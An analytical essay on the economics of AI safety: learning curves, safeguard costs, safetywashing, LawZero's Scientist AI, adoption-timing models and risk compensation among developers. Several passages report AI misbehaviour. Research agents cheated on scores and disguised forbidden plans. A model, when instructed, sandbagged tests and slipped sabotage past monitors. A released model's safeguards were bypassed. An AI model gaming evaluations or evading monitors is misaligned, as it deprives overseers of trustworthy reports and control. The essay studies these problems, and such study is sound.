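The score is the share of the "safety gap" that a method closes, where the gap is the difference between the original model's test result and a perfect one. A method that raises a model's result from 60% to 80% closes half the gap. The researchers combined the tests with a geometric mean, so a method that brought no improvement on just one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

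Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human safety researchers, each of whom had up to eight hours to devise a method. The humans submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while a human researcher earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, compared with $1,200 for one researcher working for eight hours. The agents' total leaves out the cost of the chips.

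The exercise favored the agents, which could test and revise their ideas, while the humans had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it partly reflects luck. On deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues do not treat the exercise as a direct comparison, and acknowledge that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better.

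In a further test on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The training used about 2,400 examples, which Anthropic calls roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. But the normal procedure has to deal with much more than these ten failures, so this figure greatly overstates the likely efficiency gain.

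A more basic limit is that the agents can improve only what people already know how to measure. They cannot work on problems that are new or too rare to appear in tests. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

The agents also sometimes cheated. A monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, most of which resubmitted an unchanged model to get a better score by chance. In a few cases, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of these became a reported method, but the agents were not trying especially hard to avoid detection, and future agents might.

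Automated research probably makes it cheaper to fix known, measurable problems. Progress in AI also improves the tool that lowers the cost, an advantage that solar power lacked. But Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time. Each experiment would then take much longer, and alignment might improve more slowly than capability.

### A check that is getting weaker

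Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This gave developers a convenient safety check, because a second AI model could read the reasoning and look for signs of bad intent.

Monitoring a model's reasoning may not remain a reliable check. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card, as quoted by The Stack, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes get sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors.

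OpenAI also reported that Astra was harder to jailbreak than Sol and, in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. The evasion results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitors, and they do not show that it does so unprompted. Still, a lower flag rate is less reassuring when the model has become better at hiding things from the monitors.

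The financial cost rose too. OpenAI now monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost", though it gives no figure. The problem seems to extend beyond OpenAI. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Why a cheaper safeguard is not a learning curve

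Wright's law describes the cost of making more of the same thing. AI safety is different because the level of protection that counts as adequate rises as models become more capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experience cuts the cost of any given level of protection by 20% a year, but each year's models need protection that would otherwise cost 30% more. Developers' total safety costs would still rise by 4% a year (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04), though much more slowly than the 30% they would face without that experience.

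Something like this happened with Claude Fable 5 in 2026. Anthropic judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, so it launched the model in June with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many more probably harmless cybersecurity requests than in any earlier release.

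Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5's safeguards intervened in under 5% of sessions. This is not comparable with the 0.05% of requests that the improved classifiers refused on an earlier model, because a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's safeguards cover more subjects. But Anthropic still found it necessary to block an entire field of science, even though it had recently made its classifiers so efficient.

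The tax then fell quickly. By August, Anthropic had rewritten the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Professional biology research and drug development remained blocked. Anthropic says that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the launch by weeks or months, so it in effect accepted a less useful model in order to launch sooner. If future releases follow the same pattern, the tax will jump with each more capable model and then fall as developers refine the safeguards. The average tax could rise or fall over time.

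Unlike solar panels, AI safeguards also face opponents who adapt to defeat them. Anthropic needed a second generation of classifiers partly because its testers had found new ways around the first. The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 three days after its release, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for nearly three weeks and trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic maintains that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. The extra protection still cost the company sales and made the model less useful.

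It is also hard to tell whether a safeguard works. A faulty solar panel produces less power, which its owner can see on a meter. A safeguard that has never failed may be strong, or it may not yet have been tested by a skilled attacker. If n independent attacks all fail, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a success rate above one in a million would therefore take about three million attacks, all of them unsuccessful. The result would apply only if real attackers behaved like the testers.

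Companies can reliably lower the cost of a product when they can quickly tell whether a cheaper version works as well. It is often hard to tell this quickly about safety work. A developer who cuts testing by half will usually see no difference for a long time, and may record the cut as a gain in efficiency.

### Which safety products could get cheaper?

Unlike solar panels, nuclear power in the United States has become more expensive in recent decades, even though the industry had plenty of experience. Malhotra and Schmidt offered an explanation in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (Joule, 2020). As *Which Technologies Have Learning Curves?* summarises it, costs fall fastest for simple, standardised products and slowest for those that are complex or need adapting to each customer or site.

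A solar cell is much the same on a roof in the United States as in a power station in India, so an improvement at one factory can spread to the whole industry. Designers of nuclear plants have to adapt each plant to its site and to local rules, and changing one component often means adjusting many others. A plant can take ten years from the first study to operation, so engineers may wait a decade to find out whether an idea worked. Each plant also costs billions of dollars, which keeps out competitors who might have found savings.

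Regulation also added to American nuclear costs, because safety rules kept changing, which made it harder to apply the lessons of one project to the next. France and South Korea kept costs lower by building standard designs, though other countries did not benefit. Some of the extra American spending may have made reactors safer, which a price per watt does not measure.

Classifiers resemble solar cells in several of these respects. The same kind of classifier can screen every conversation with a model, and a developer can train and test a new version within weeks. Classifiers are simple to use, and there is plenty of room to improve how they are made. Developers have to fit a probe to each new model because it reads that model's internal numbers, but they can reuse the training method. Automated tests for known kinds of misbehaviour should get cheaper for similar reasons. Automated software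 repair is another good candidate for falling costs. The natural measure is cost per flaw, which can be estimated from a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

An expert assessment of whether a new frontier model could escape human control is closer to a nuclear plant. Experts must work out what to look for in each model, and a later change to its training or the tools it can use may undermine their conclusions. They also get few chances to learn. AISI studied just over 30 frontier systems in its first two years, so at that pace it would take another two years to double its experience. Even at a solar-like learning rate of 20%, the cost per assessment would fall by only about a tenth a year, and the assessments are likely to become more demanding.

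Standardising these assessments would help, as it did for French reactors, but there is less time to settle on a good standard for AI. *Which Technologies Have Learning Curves?* points out that an early official standard for car batteries would have prevented later improvements in how manufacturers build them into vehicles. A premature safety test could be worse, because developers would train their models to pass it. When Chen and colleagues let their agents optimise for a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests of the same failure. A standard for AI safety would therefore need several different tests, some of them secret, and regular replacement of any that stop being informative. These measures would cost money, offsetting some of the savings from standardisation.

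Subsidies for buyers helped solar power because extra sales lowered costs. A government could reasonably hope for something similar if it paid hospitals or small software firms to adopt standard classifiers and repair tools. Paying for more expert assessments could still be worthwhile, as it is for aircraft inspections, but the government should expect to keep paying.

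## Can safety technology replace dangerous AI, or only be added to it?

A government that pays hospitals to adopt standard classifiers also helps to sell the AI models that the classifiers screen. Classifiers and models are complements, like petrol and cars, so a fall in the price of one increases demand for the other. Solar subsidies did not help to sell coal power in this way, because solar and coal power are substitutes. A factory that buys more of one needs less of the other, so a lower price for solar reduces demand for coal.

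By this test, most safety technology is a complement of frontier AI. Suppose an AI assistant would save a hospital $100,000 a year and costs $70,000, but the hospital expects its mistakes to cost another $50,000 (these numbers are invented). The hospital doesn't buy it. Then a company offers a $5,000 safeguard that cuts the expected cost of mistakes to $10,000. The total cost is now $85,000, so the hospital buys both. Each assistant with the safeguard does a fifth as much harm, so total harm falls unless the number in use grows at least fivefold.

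Many real buyers hesitate for similar reasons. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses from AI. He also cites a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that investment in AI trust and security could pay for itself by reassuring companies enough to adopt AI. Safer use of a valuable product is a benefit and may justify a subsidy. But safety technology that encourages companies to adopt AI is unlikely to replace dangerous AI, just as making coal plants more attractive is unlikely to reduce coal use.

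### How alignment research helped to sell chatbots

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that began as alignment research, is the standard example of a capability externality from safety research.

After its first round of training, a language model only continues text. If a user types a question, the model may add more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes this in stages. First, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one in each pair. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score r. In the usual version, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))), so an answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. Finally, developers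 adjust the language model by trial and error so that its answers earn higher scores.

Training models on human feedback appealed to alignment researchers because people can often recognise good behaviour even though nobody can write down a formula for it. People also prefer useful answers, so the same training produced a better product. OpenAI used it for ChatGPT, whose success in late 2022 brought the whole industry attention and money, some of which paid for larger models.

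Researchers disagree about how much RLHF sped up AI. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) rejected the claim that his work on the method between 2017 and 2020 did more harm than good. He thought RLHF had little effect on AI companies' revenue at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also warned against treating any progress in RLHF as progress in alignment.

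A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT, because he thought RLHF was almost the only thing that set ChatGPT apart from the earlier GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of research investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He credited most of this effect to RLHF. Another commenter on Christiano's post doubted that the field would have gone without RLHF for long, since the team that built ChatGPT already specialised in reinforcement learning and would probably have found this technique or something equally good.

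The $10 billion figure is a guess with no calculation behind it, and ChatGPT also ran on a newer model than the original GPT-3. What would have happened without the alignment researchers matters more. If another team would have built an equivalent product a year later, the research brought a year of investment forward, which is a much smaller effect than creating the whole boom.

However, this defence also reduces the credit that the research deserves. If companies would soon have developed RLHF for commercial reasons, the world would soon have had its safety benefits too. Starting early might still have helped by giving researchers longer to study the method's weaknesses. Safety methods that are also profitable are awkward for a public funder, because companies have strong reasons to pay for the work themselves and it's the work most likely to speed up AI.

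### Telling safety apart from capability

A funder who wants to avoid this needs to know which safety work merely follows general progress. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigates the question by comparing models' scores on safety tests with their general ability. The title refers to presenting an ordinary gain in capability as an advance in safety.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined these into a single capability score, using the weighted sum that captured the most variation between models, about 71%. For each safety test, they then calculated how closely the models' ranking on that test matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and a negative number means that more capable models tended to be less safe.

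| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, also used in research on supervision | 0.78 |
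| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions about people | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful or power-seeking behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. The benchmarks at the top of the table therefore correlated with general ability at least as closely as ordinary capability tests did. A company could improve its scores on those benchmarks just by training a bigger model.

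How a property is measured can matter as much as which property is measured. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across language models, because it depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation with accuracy of only 0.20.

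A safety property can be valuable even if it correlates highly with model ability. But if better models naturally repeat fewer falsehoods, for example, there is less need for public money to reduce them. The case for funding is stronger for the properties at the bottom of the table, which ordinary progress did not improve. Sycophancy, for instance, got worse as models improved. The correlations cannot separate ability from effort, since the companies with the best models may also have spent the most on safety.

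These models are now old, and later studies found a weaker connection. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined safety tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. Among models from the same organisation, the correlation between capability and safety averaged −0.14 for one measure of misaligned behaviour and 0.26 for resistance to jailbreaks. After adjusting for capability, the organisation that built the model explained about a third of the variation in the first measure and more than half in the second. The sample was small, with 22 models in the jailbreak test, but the result fits AISI's finding that capability explains little of the variation in robustness. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, also found that safety-specific training reduced vulnerabilities substantially more than general progress would predict.

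Targeted work therefore seems to make a difference, but that difference is still hard to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same capability ranked models in similar orders, while tests supposedly of the same safety property often did not. Each property may have several aspects, so this does not prove that the tests are bad. But it is another reason not to base a standard or a subsidy on a single test.

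### Narrow tools

A substitute for frontier AI would do the jobs people want from it without having its dangerous abilities. The simplest candidate is a tool built for one task. For example, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is useful to biologists but cannot plan a cyberattack.

Specialised products can outperform general ones while still depending on them. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* reports that the company's legal product fully completed 20.8% of 120 legal assignments, compared with 15.0% for its general model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra for Law is GPT-6.2 Astra with a legal search index and instructions for research and writing added, so a law firm that buys it adds to the demand for frontier AI.

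This is only one product, but the economics behind it are fairly general. A developer can train a frontier model once and sell it to lawyers, programmers and accountants, so adapting it to one more profession is cheap. The maker of a truly narrow legal model has to recover its whole development cost from lawyers. Lawyers also write emails and handle spreadsheets, so they may prefer one system that does everything. Narrow tools have better prospects where the task needs special data and little general knowledge, as in predicting protein shapes. But much of what they replace there is laboratory work rather than frontier AI.

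### Scientist AI

The most ambitious attempt at a substitute comes from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, launched in June 2025. Its design, Scientist AI, is meant to understand the world without pursuing goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces the danger of current models to their training. Models that imitate human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and rewarding models for pleasing people teaches them to choose answers for the effects those answers will have.

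Scientist AI is built around a Predictor, which receives a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its developers plan two main changes to training. The first is to rewrite the data to separate facts from claims. *AI Safety* (2026) explains that if a company announces that its product is safe, the data would record only that the company said so, and the Predictor would have to judge the product's safety from all the evidence. The second is that nothing the Predictor causes after release would count as a reward or penalty in its training. It could forecast how people will react to an answer, but training would never favour an answer because of that reaction.

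Bengio and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Its main result is a bound:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all possible Predictors with a similar training error, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If one in a billion were dangerous and training could make them at most a thousand times more common, the risk would be at most one in a million. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured R or C for a real system. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a Predictor that helped cause a disaster would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to stay small because training never rewards such coordination.

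The argument is plausible, but much work remains. Bengio and colleagues specify what rewriting the data must achieve but don't provide a finished method. Their guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes, people who misuse an honest Predictor, or agents that somebody builds around the Predictor. The last gap is serious for a product meant to compete with agents.

LawZero's funding has grown quickly. It started with $30 million, enough for about 18 months, and 15 staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). Patriquin reports that it had about 40 staff by July 2026. The chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources by the end of that month. In September, LawZero (2026) announced "up to" C$300 million from Canada and Germany to pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and computing infrastructure in Canada. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt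 Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* puts the contributions at C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany. This is a large sum for a safety project but small next to OpenAI's valuation, which was US$852 billion in March.

LawZero has no product to judge yet, but it plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a November 2026 article. Its Scientist AI will first be used as a guardrail for other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI will estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the risk is too high. Catherine Saine, a LawZero vice-president, told Patriquin that "maybe at the end" there would be a new model that could be an alternative to ChatGPT or Claude.

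So the best-funded candidate for a substitute will start as a complement. A good guardrail would make other companies' agents safer and therefore easier to sell. The guardrail could still be worth far more than C$300 million, especially if it caught a rare catastrophic action, but it would not reduce the number of agents in use.

Scientist AI could later compete where customers want a reliable answer, such as in forecasting or choosing which scientific hypothesis to test. It seems less likely to compete where they want a finished job. A company that pays an agent to repair its software gets little from a well-calibrated probability that a repair would work. LawZero could add software that turns predictions into actions, and Bengio and colleagues allow for this, but the product would then need a new safety argument. Solar power didn't face this problem in competing with coal, because electricity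 is equally useful from either source.

Partial success would also help less in AI than in energy. Replacing 90% of coal power with solar removes about 90% of coal's emissions, but if Scientist AI won 90% of the market, one developer in the other 10% could still build a system that escaped human control.

### What waiting buys

If safety technology mostly doesn't displace risky AI, slowing the spread of risky AI might still require limits. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models what society gains by adopting a transformative technology slowly.

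In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows in advance whether the new technology will eventually cause a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. If it does, each sector using it suffers damage proportional to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors can't switch back to the old one.

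Waiting is valuable because every quiet year is mild evidence that no disaster is coming. Let μ be the probability that one is coming, and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so. After t quiet years:

μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (1 − μ₀ + μ₀e^(−λt))

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability of disaster and assume that a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years on average to arrive. The probability then falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40.

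A sector should adopt the new technology once its potential damage, measured relative to the technology's output, is below a threshold L:

L = α + (ρ − g_N) · [(α − e^(−q)) / (μλη) − e^(−q) / (ρ − g_O)]

Here α is how well the new technology suits the sector, q is the logarithm of the ratio of new to old quality, ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, g_N and g_O are the growth rates of the new and old technologies, and η is the chance that a sector cannot switch back. The product μλη measures the danger of a disaster in a sector that cannot switch back. As this product shrinks, L rises and more sectors should adopt the new technology.

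In Acemoglu and Lensman's first numerical example, the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, damage ranges from one to five times output, and half the sectors cannot switch back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years. Putting their numbers into the formula gives adoption in 3% of sectors after 20 years, 29% after 30 and 78% after 40. If the technology raises growth to 3.8% instead, only 30% of sectors should have adopted it after 40 years. A faster-growing technology becomes more dangerous sooner, and its long-run benefits are so large that a short delay sacrifices relatively little. In the version published in 2024, they make clear that faster growth calls for slower adoption only if the damage is large.

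Private companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. In one example, a company counts only the square root of the damage, so it treats damage of four times its sector's output as if it were two times. By the formula, it adopts after about 29 years but should wait about 40. Acemoglu and Lensman discuss a tax that charges each sector for the damage it ignores. They also suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-damage sectors may use the technology freely while the most dangerous uses stay off limits until a set date.

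Safety spending can replace some of this waiting. If better shutdown and recovery tools halved the chance of getting stuck, then under the formula, adoption could reach 22% of sectors after 20 years, instead of 3%. Acemoglu and Lensman agree that faster adoption can become optimal if something prevents misuse.

However, a subsidy can't replace years without a disaster, because in the model the only way to learn whether one is coming is to wait. It also doesn't make companies account for the harm they do to others. A safeguard that mainly protects its buyer, for example from lawsuits, would lead companies to adopt AI even earlier without preventing most of the harm to outsiders.

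### How far to trust the model

The assumption that people learn just by waiting is convenient but doubtful. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that the conclusion can reverse if society discovers harms by using AI. Faster adoption then reveals problems sooner, and the case for it is stronger if people can undo it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real-world use.

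Gans's argument is convincing for harms like these, which build up gradually and leave time to respond. It's much weaker for an engineered pandemic, where the first clear evidence might be the disaster itself. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption could speed up learning or increase the risk, and leave both possibilities to future work.

Research might also shorten the wait. If a disaster would take two years on average to appear, instead of 20, the formula gives full adoption after about 12 years. Good testing could have a similar effect by exposing a danger before it did any damage. This is probably the best argument within the model for spending public money on evaluations. But in the model, the disaster is equally likely to arrive in any year. If the danger instead appears only above some level of capability, ten safe years with weak AI systems would reveal little about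 a strong one.

The model also covers only the use of AI, while many proposed restrictions apply to its development. In the model, the new technology improves at the same rate however few sectors use it, and it does no harm until somebody adopts it. The model therefore can't be used to decide whether to pause the training of a frontier model that might escape from the laboratory. Acemoglu and Lensman also stress that their parameter values are hugely uncertain, so the 40-year figure is not a forecast.

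The case for the sandbox is stronger than the case for the timetable. The sandbox would let schools and law firms learn about ordinary harms by using AI, as Gans recommends, while keeping uses with irreversible consequences closed for longer. Public money could pay for testing in the meantime. Keeping the dangerous uses closed would still require a binding rule, because the companies that want to open them would not bear most of the damage.

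## Do safety gains lead developers to take more risk?

A company that bears only part of the damage its products cause may respond to a better safeguard by building or releasing something more dangerous. That would cancel some of the safety gain, and in principle could cancel all of it. Economists have studied the same problem in energy efficiency and road safety for decades.

### Rebound in energy use

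Suppose a new engine cuts a car's fuel use per kilometre by 25%. Driving is now cheaper, so the owner drives 10% further. Fuel use falls to 82.5% of its old level (0.75 × 1.1), a saving of 17.5% instead of 25%. The extra driving cancels 30% of the expected saving, which economists call a direct rebound of 30%. If the owner drove more than a third further, fuel use would rise above its old level, which is called backfire.

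Economy-wide rebound includes indirect effects. The owner may spend the money saved on a flight. Lower demand for petrol reduces its price, so other people buy more, and cheaper transport may make new kinds of business profitable. The economist William Stanley Jevons made the classic argument of this kind in 1865. He expected more efficient steam engines to increase Britain's use of coal, because people would find many more uses for cheaper steam power.

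Later research gives Jevons little support as a general rule. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2016) reviewed the evidence in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* and found little sign of backfire, so efficiency normally still saves energy. They were less sure about economy-wide rebound, especially where efficiency leads to new inventions and faster productivity growth. Jevons's argument depended on these effects, as does Donald's case against relying on subsidies alone.

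Gillingham and his co-authors also distinguish an efficiency gain that costs nothing from one that a policy brings about. A rule that makes cars more efficient may also make them more expensive, which leaves owners with less money for extra driving. By the same reasoning, a mandatory safeguard that uses a lot of extra computing power should cause less rebound than an equally effective one that uses none.

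### Risk compensation on roads and racetracks

In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman studied what happened after the United States required safety equipment in cars. Deaths among people inside cars fell, but deaths among pedestrians and motorcyclists rose. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* gives his tentative explanation that drivers who were less likely to die in a crash drove more "intensely". It also cites later studies in which drivers with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front more closely.

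Many other studies, including some that followed up Peltzman's, found little or no risk compensation. This may be partly because drivers take years to notice that their cars have become safer, so a short study would miss the change in how they drive. But studies usually find that safety measures do some good even after people adjust.

Motor racing is an exception. A 2010 study of NASCAR, an American racing series, found that a compulsory head-and-neck restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, but the number of accidents per race rose. Racing drivers have more to gain from speed than commuters do, because going slightly faster may win them the race rather than just get them home a minute earlier. Competing AI developers are more like racing drivers in this respect.

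In both Peltzman's study and the NASCAR study, the equipment protected the drivers themselves, which gave them a reason to be less careful, and others bore some of the consequences. This suggests that a safeguard that mainly protects an AI developer from lawsuits or embarrassment would encourage more risk-taking than software repairs that protect hospitals. A developer that never considered the harm to hospitals has no reason to change its plans when that harm falls. The repairs could still affect its plans indirectly, if regulators or the public became more relaxed about dangerous models.

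### A model of one cautious developer

The economist Philip Trammell set out a simple model of risk compensation in AI in 2024. People outside a company do an amount of safety work, S. The company then chooses how capable a system to deploy, C. The system either causes a catastrophe, which the company values at zero, or turns out to be safe. The probability that everyone survives is

P = e^(−C/S)

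More capability lowers this probability and more safety work raises it. If everyone survives, the company's payoff is C + k, where k is the value it places on a world without the new system. Its expected payoff is therefore e^(−C/S) · (C + k).

Raising C slightly increases the payoff from survival by a proportion 1/(C + k) and reduces the probability of survival by a proportion 1/S. The company does best where these are equal, at C = S − k, or at zero if S is less than k. Putting this choice back into the first formula gives a survival probability of e^(−(1 − k/S)). When k is positive, meaning that the company would rather live without the system than die from it, this probability falls as S rises. With k = 1:

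| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Survival probability | Survival probability if C cannot exceed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 88% |

Doubling safety work from 2 to 4 makes a catastrophe more likely, because the company triples the capability it deploys. This makes sense for the company, whose expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89, but anyone who gains little from the extra capability is worse off.

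The last column shows the effect of a limit. If a rule holds C at 1, the same safety work raises survival from 61% to 78%, and the company's expected payoff still rises, to 1.56. In this model, safety spending works well alongside a limit but can't replace it.

The severity of the result depends on k. If the company regards life without the system as just as bad as catastrophe (k = 0), the chance of survival stays at 37% however much safety work others do. More safety work raises that chance only if the company regards life without the system as worse than catastrophe.

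Overconfidence makes things worse. Suppose S is 2 but the company believes it is 4. It deploys a capability of 3 instead of 1, and the true survival probability drops from 61% to 22%. A safety method that looks twice as good as it is could therefore be worse than no new method.

The model exaggerates compensation in at least two ways. The company responds fully and at once, whereas a real company might take months or years, and the world would be safer in the meantime. The benefits of capability also grow without limit in the model. Aviation shows how a limit reduces compensation. If aircraft still crashed as often as the first prototypes did, hardly anyone would fly and fewer people would die in crashes, so early safety improvements probably increased deaths by making flying popular. Later improvements made each flight much safer with little offset, because airlines had little to gain from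 flying more recklessly.

The model also omits the possibility that companies will spend less of their own money on safety when governments fund safety research, which would make public spending less effective. Economists call this crowding out. As an invented example, if a government pays $100 million for safety research and companies respond by cutting their own safety budgets by $60 million, total spending rises by only $40 million. Crowding out can happen even if companies deploy exactly the same systems as before.

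### Are developers holding back now?

A developer can respond to safety gains by taking more risk only if it has been holding back for the sake of safety. A company that already builds the most capable system it can cannot move faster when safety improves.

One critic of Trammell's argument doubted that developers were showing meaningful restraint and thought it plausible that they never would. If so, they have no restraint to relax when safety improves, and safety work is simply good. The critic added that much safety research helps people agree on how large the risks are, which makes it less likely that one unusually optimistic developer will press ahead. Trammell largely agreed about the present, but expected the problem to grow once companies could build systems with huge benefits and large risks. They would then have a strong reason to hold back and would gain a lot from each improvement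 in safety.

Public statements from 2026 mostly support the critic on the speed of development. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but thought such a deal would be very hard to enforce. Both are presumably moving faster than they would like. One likely reason is that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals (*International AI Safety Report 2026*).

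This could change. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities to give safety research and institutions time to catch up, and several rival executives supported him. If companies did slow down on these terms, every advance in safety would give them a reason to speed up. This would be deliberate risk compensation, but it might be sensible if the advances were real.

Trammell's model also assumes that the company adjusts capability to the true level of safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* explains when companies might not do this. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that might misbehave, considers a developer that shares safety researchers' concerns but is in a hurry. This developer will choose whatever reduces risk most relative to what it gives up. A developer under pressure from regulators,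 staff or the public will instead choose whatever satisfies them, which may do little for safety.

A company of the second kind might not respond to a real safety advance that no outsider understands, but it might release a riskier model after adopting a measure that impresses its critics. This makes independent testing of safeguards more valuable to public funders, because testing limits how much risk a company can justify with a weak safeguard.

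### Competing developers

When several developers compete, each has to consider how its rivals will use the same safety advance. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) explored this in their *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. At a given state of knowledge, a developer has to trade safety against capability. A safety advance lets it have more of both, but competition pushes it to use the gain for capability.

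Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, explains that competition can wipe out the benefit of a small advance. A larger advance helps once companies reach a "performance boundary", where further capability isn't worth the cost.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the pattern. Suppose competition makes each company willing to run a 20% risk of disaster, and no company can raise performance above 10. If each unit of performance adds 4 percentage points of risk, companies choose a performance of 5. If a safety advance cuts the added risk to 3 points per unit, they raise performance to 6.7, and the risk stays at 20%. At 2 points per unit, they reach the limit of 10, still with a 20% risk. Only safety advances beyond that point reduce the risk. At 1 point per unit, for example, performance stays at 10 and the risk falls to 10%.

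Oddly, this implies that safety research helps most when companies are reckless, because they are already at the limit of capability. A legal cap could set that limit lower, so that even small safety advances would reduce risk.

Modeling Cooperation is less pessimistic than Trammell about safety advances raising total risk. In its model, this can happen only if the advance works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins the race, a combination it considers highly unlikely in practice. But the model leaves out the possibility that safety work could add risk by making systems more capable and so moving the boundary itself.

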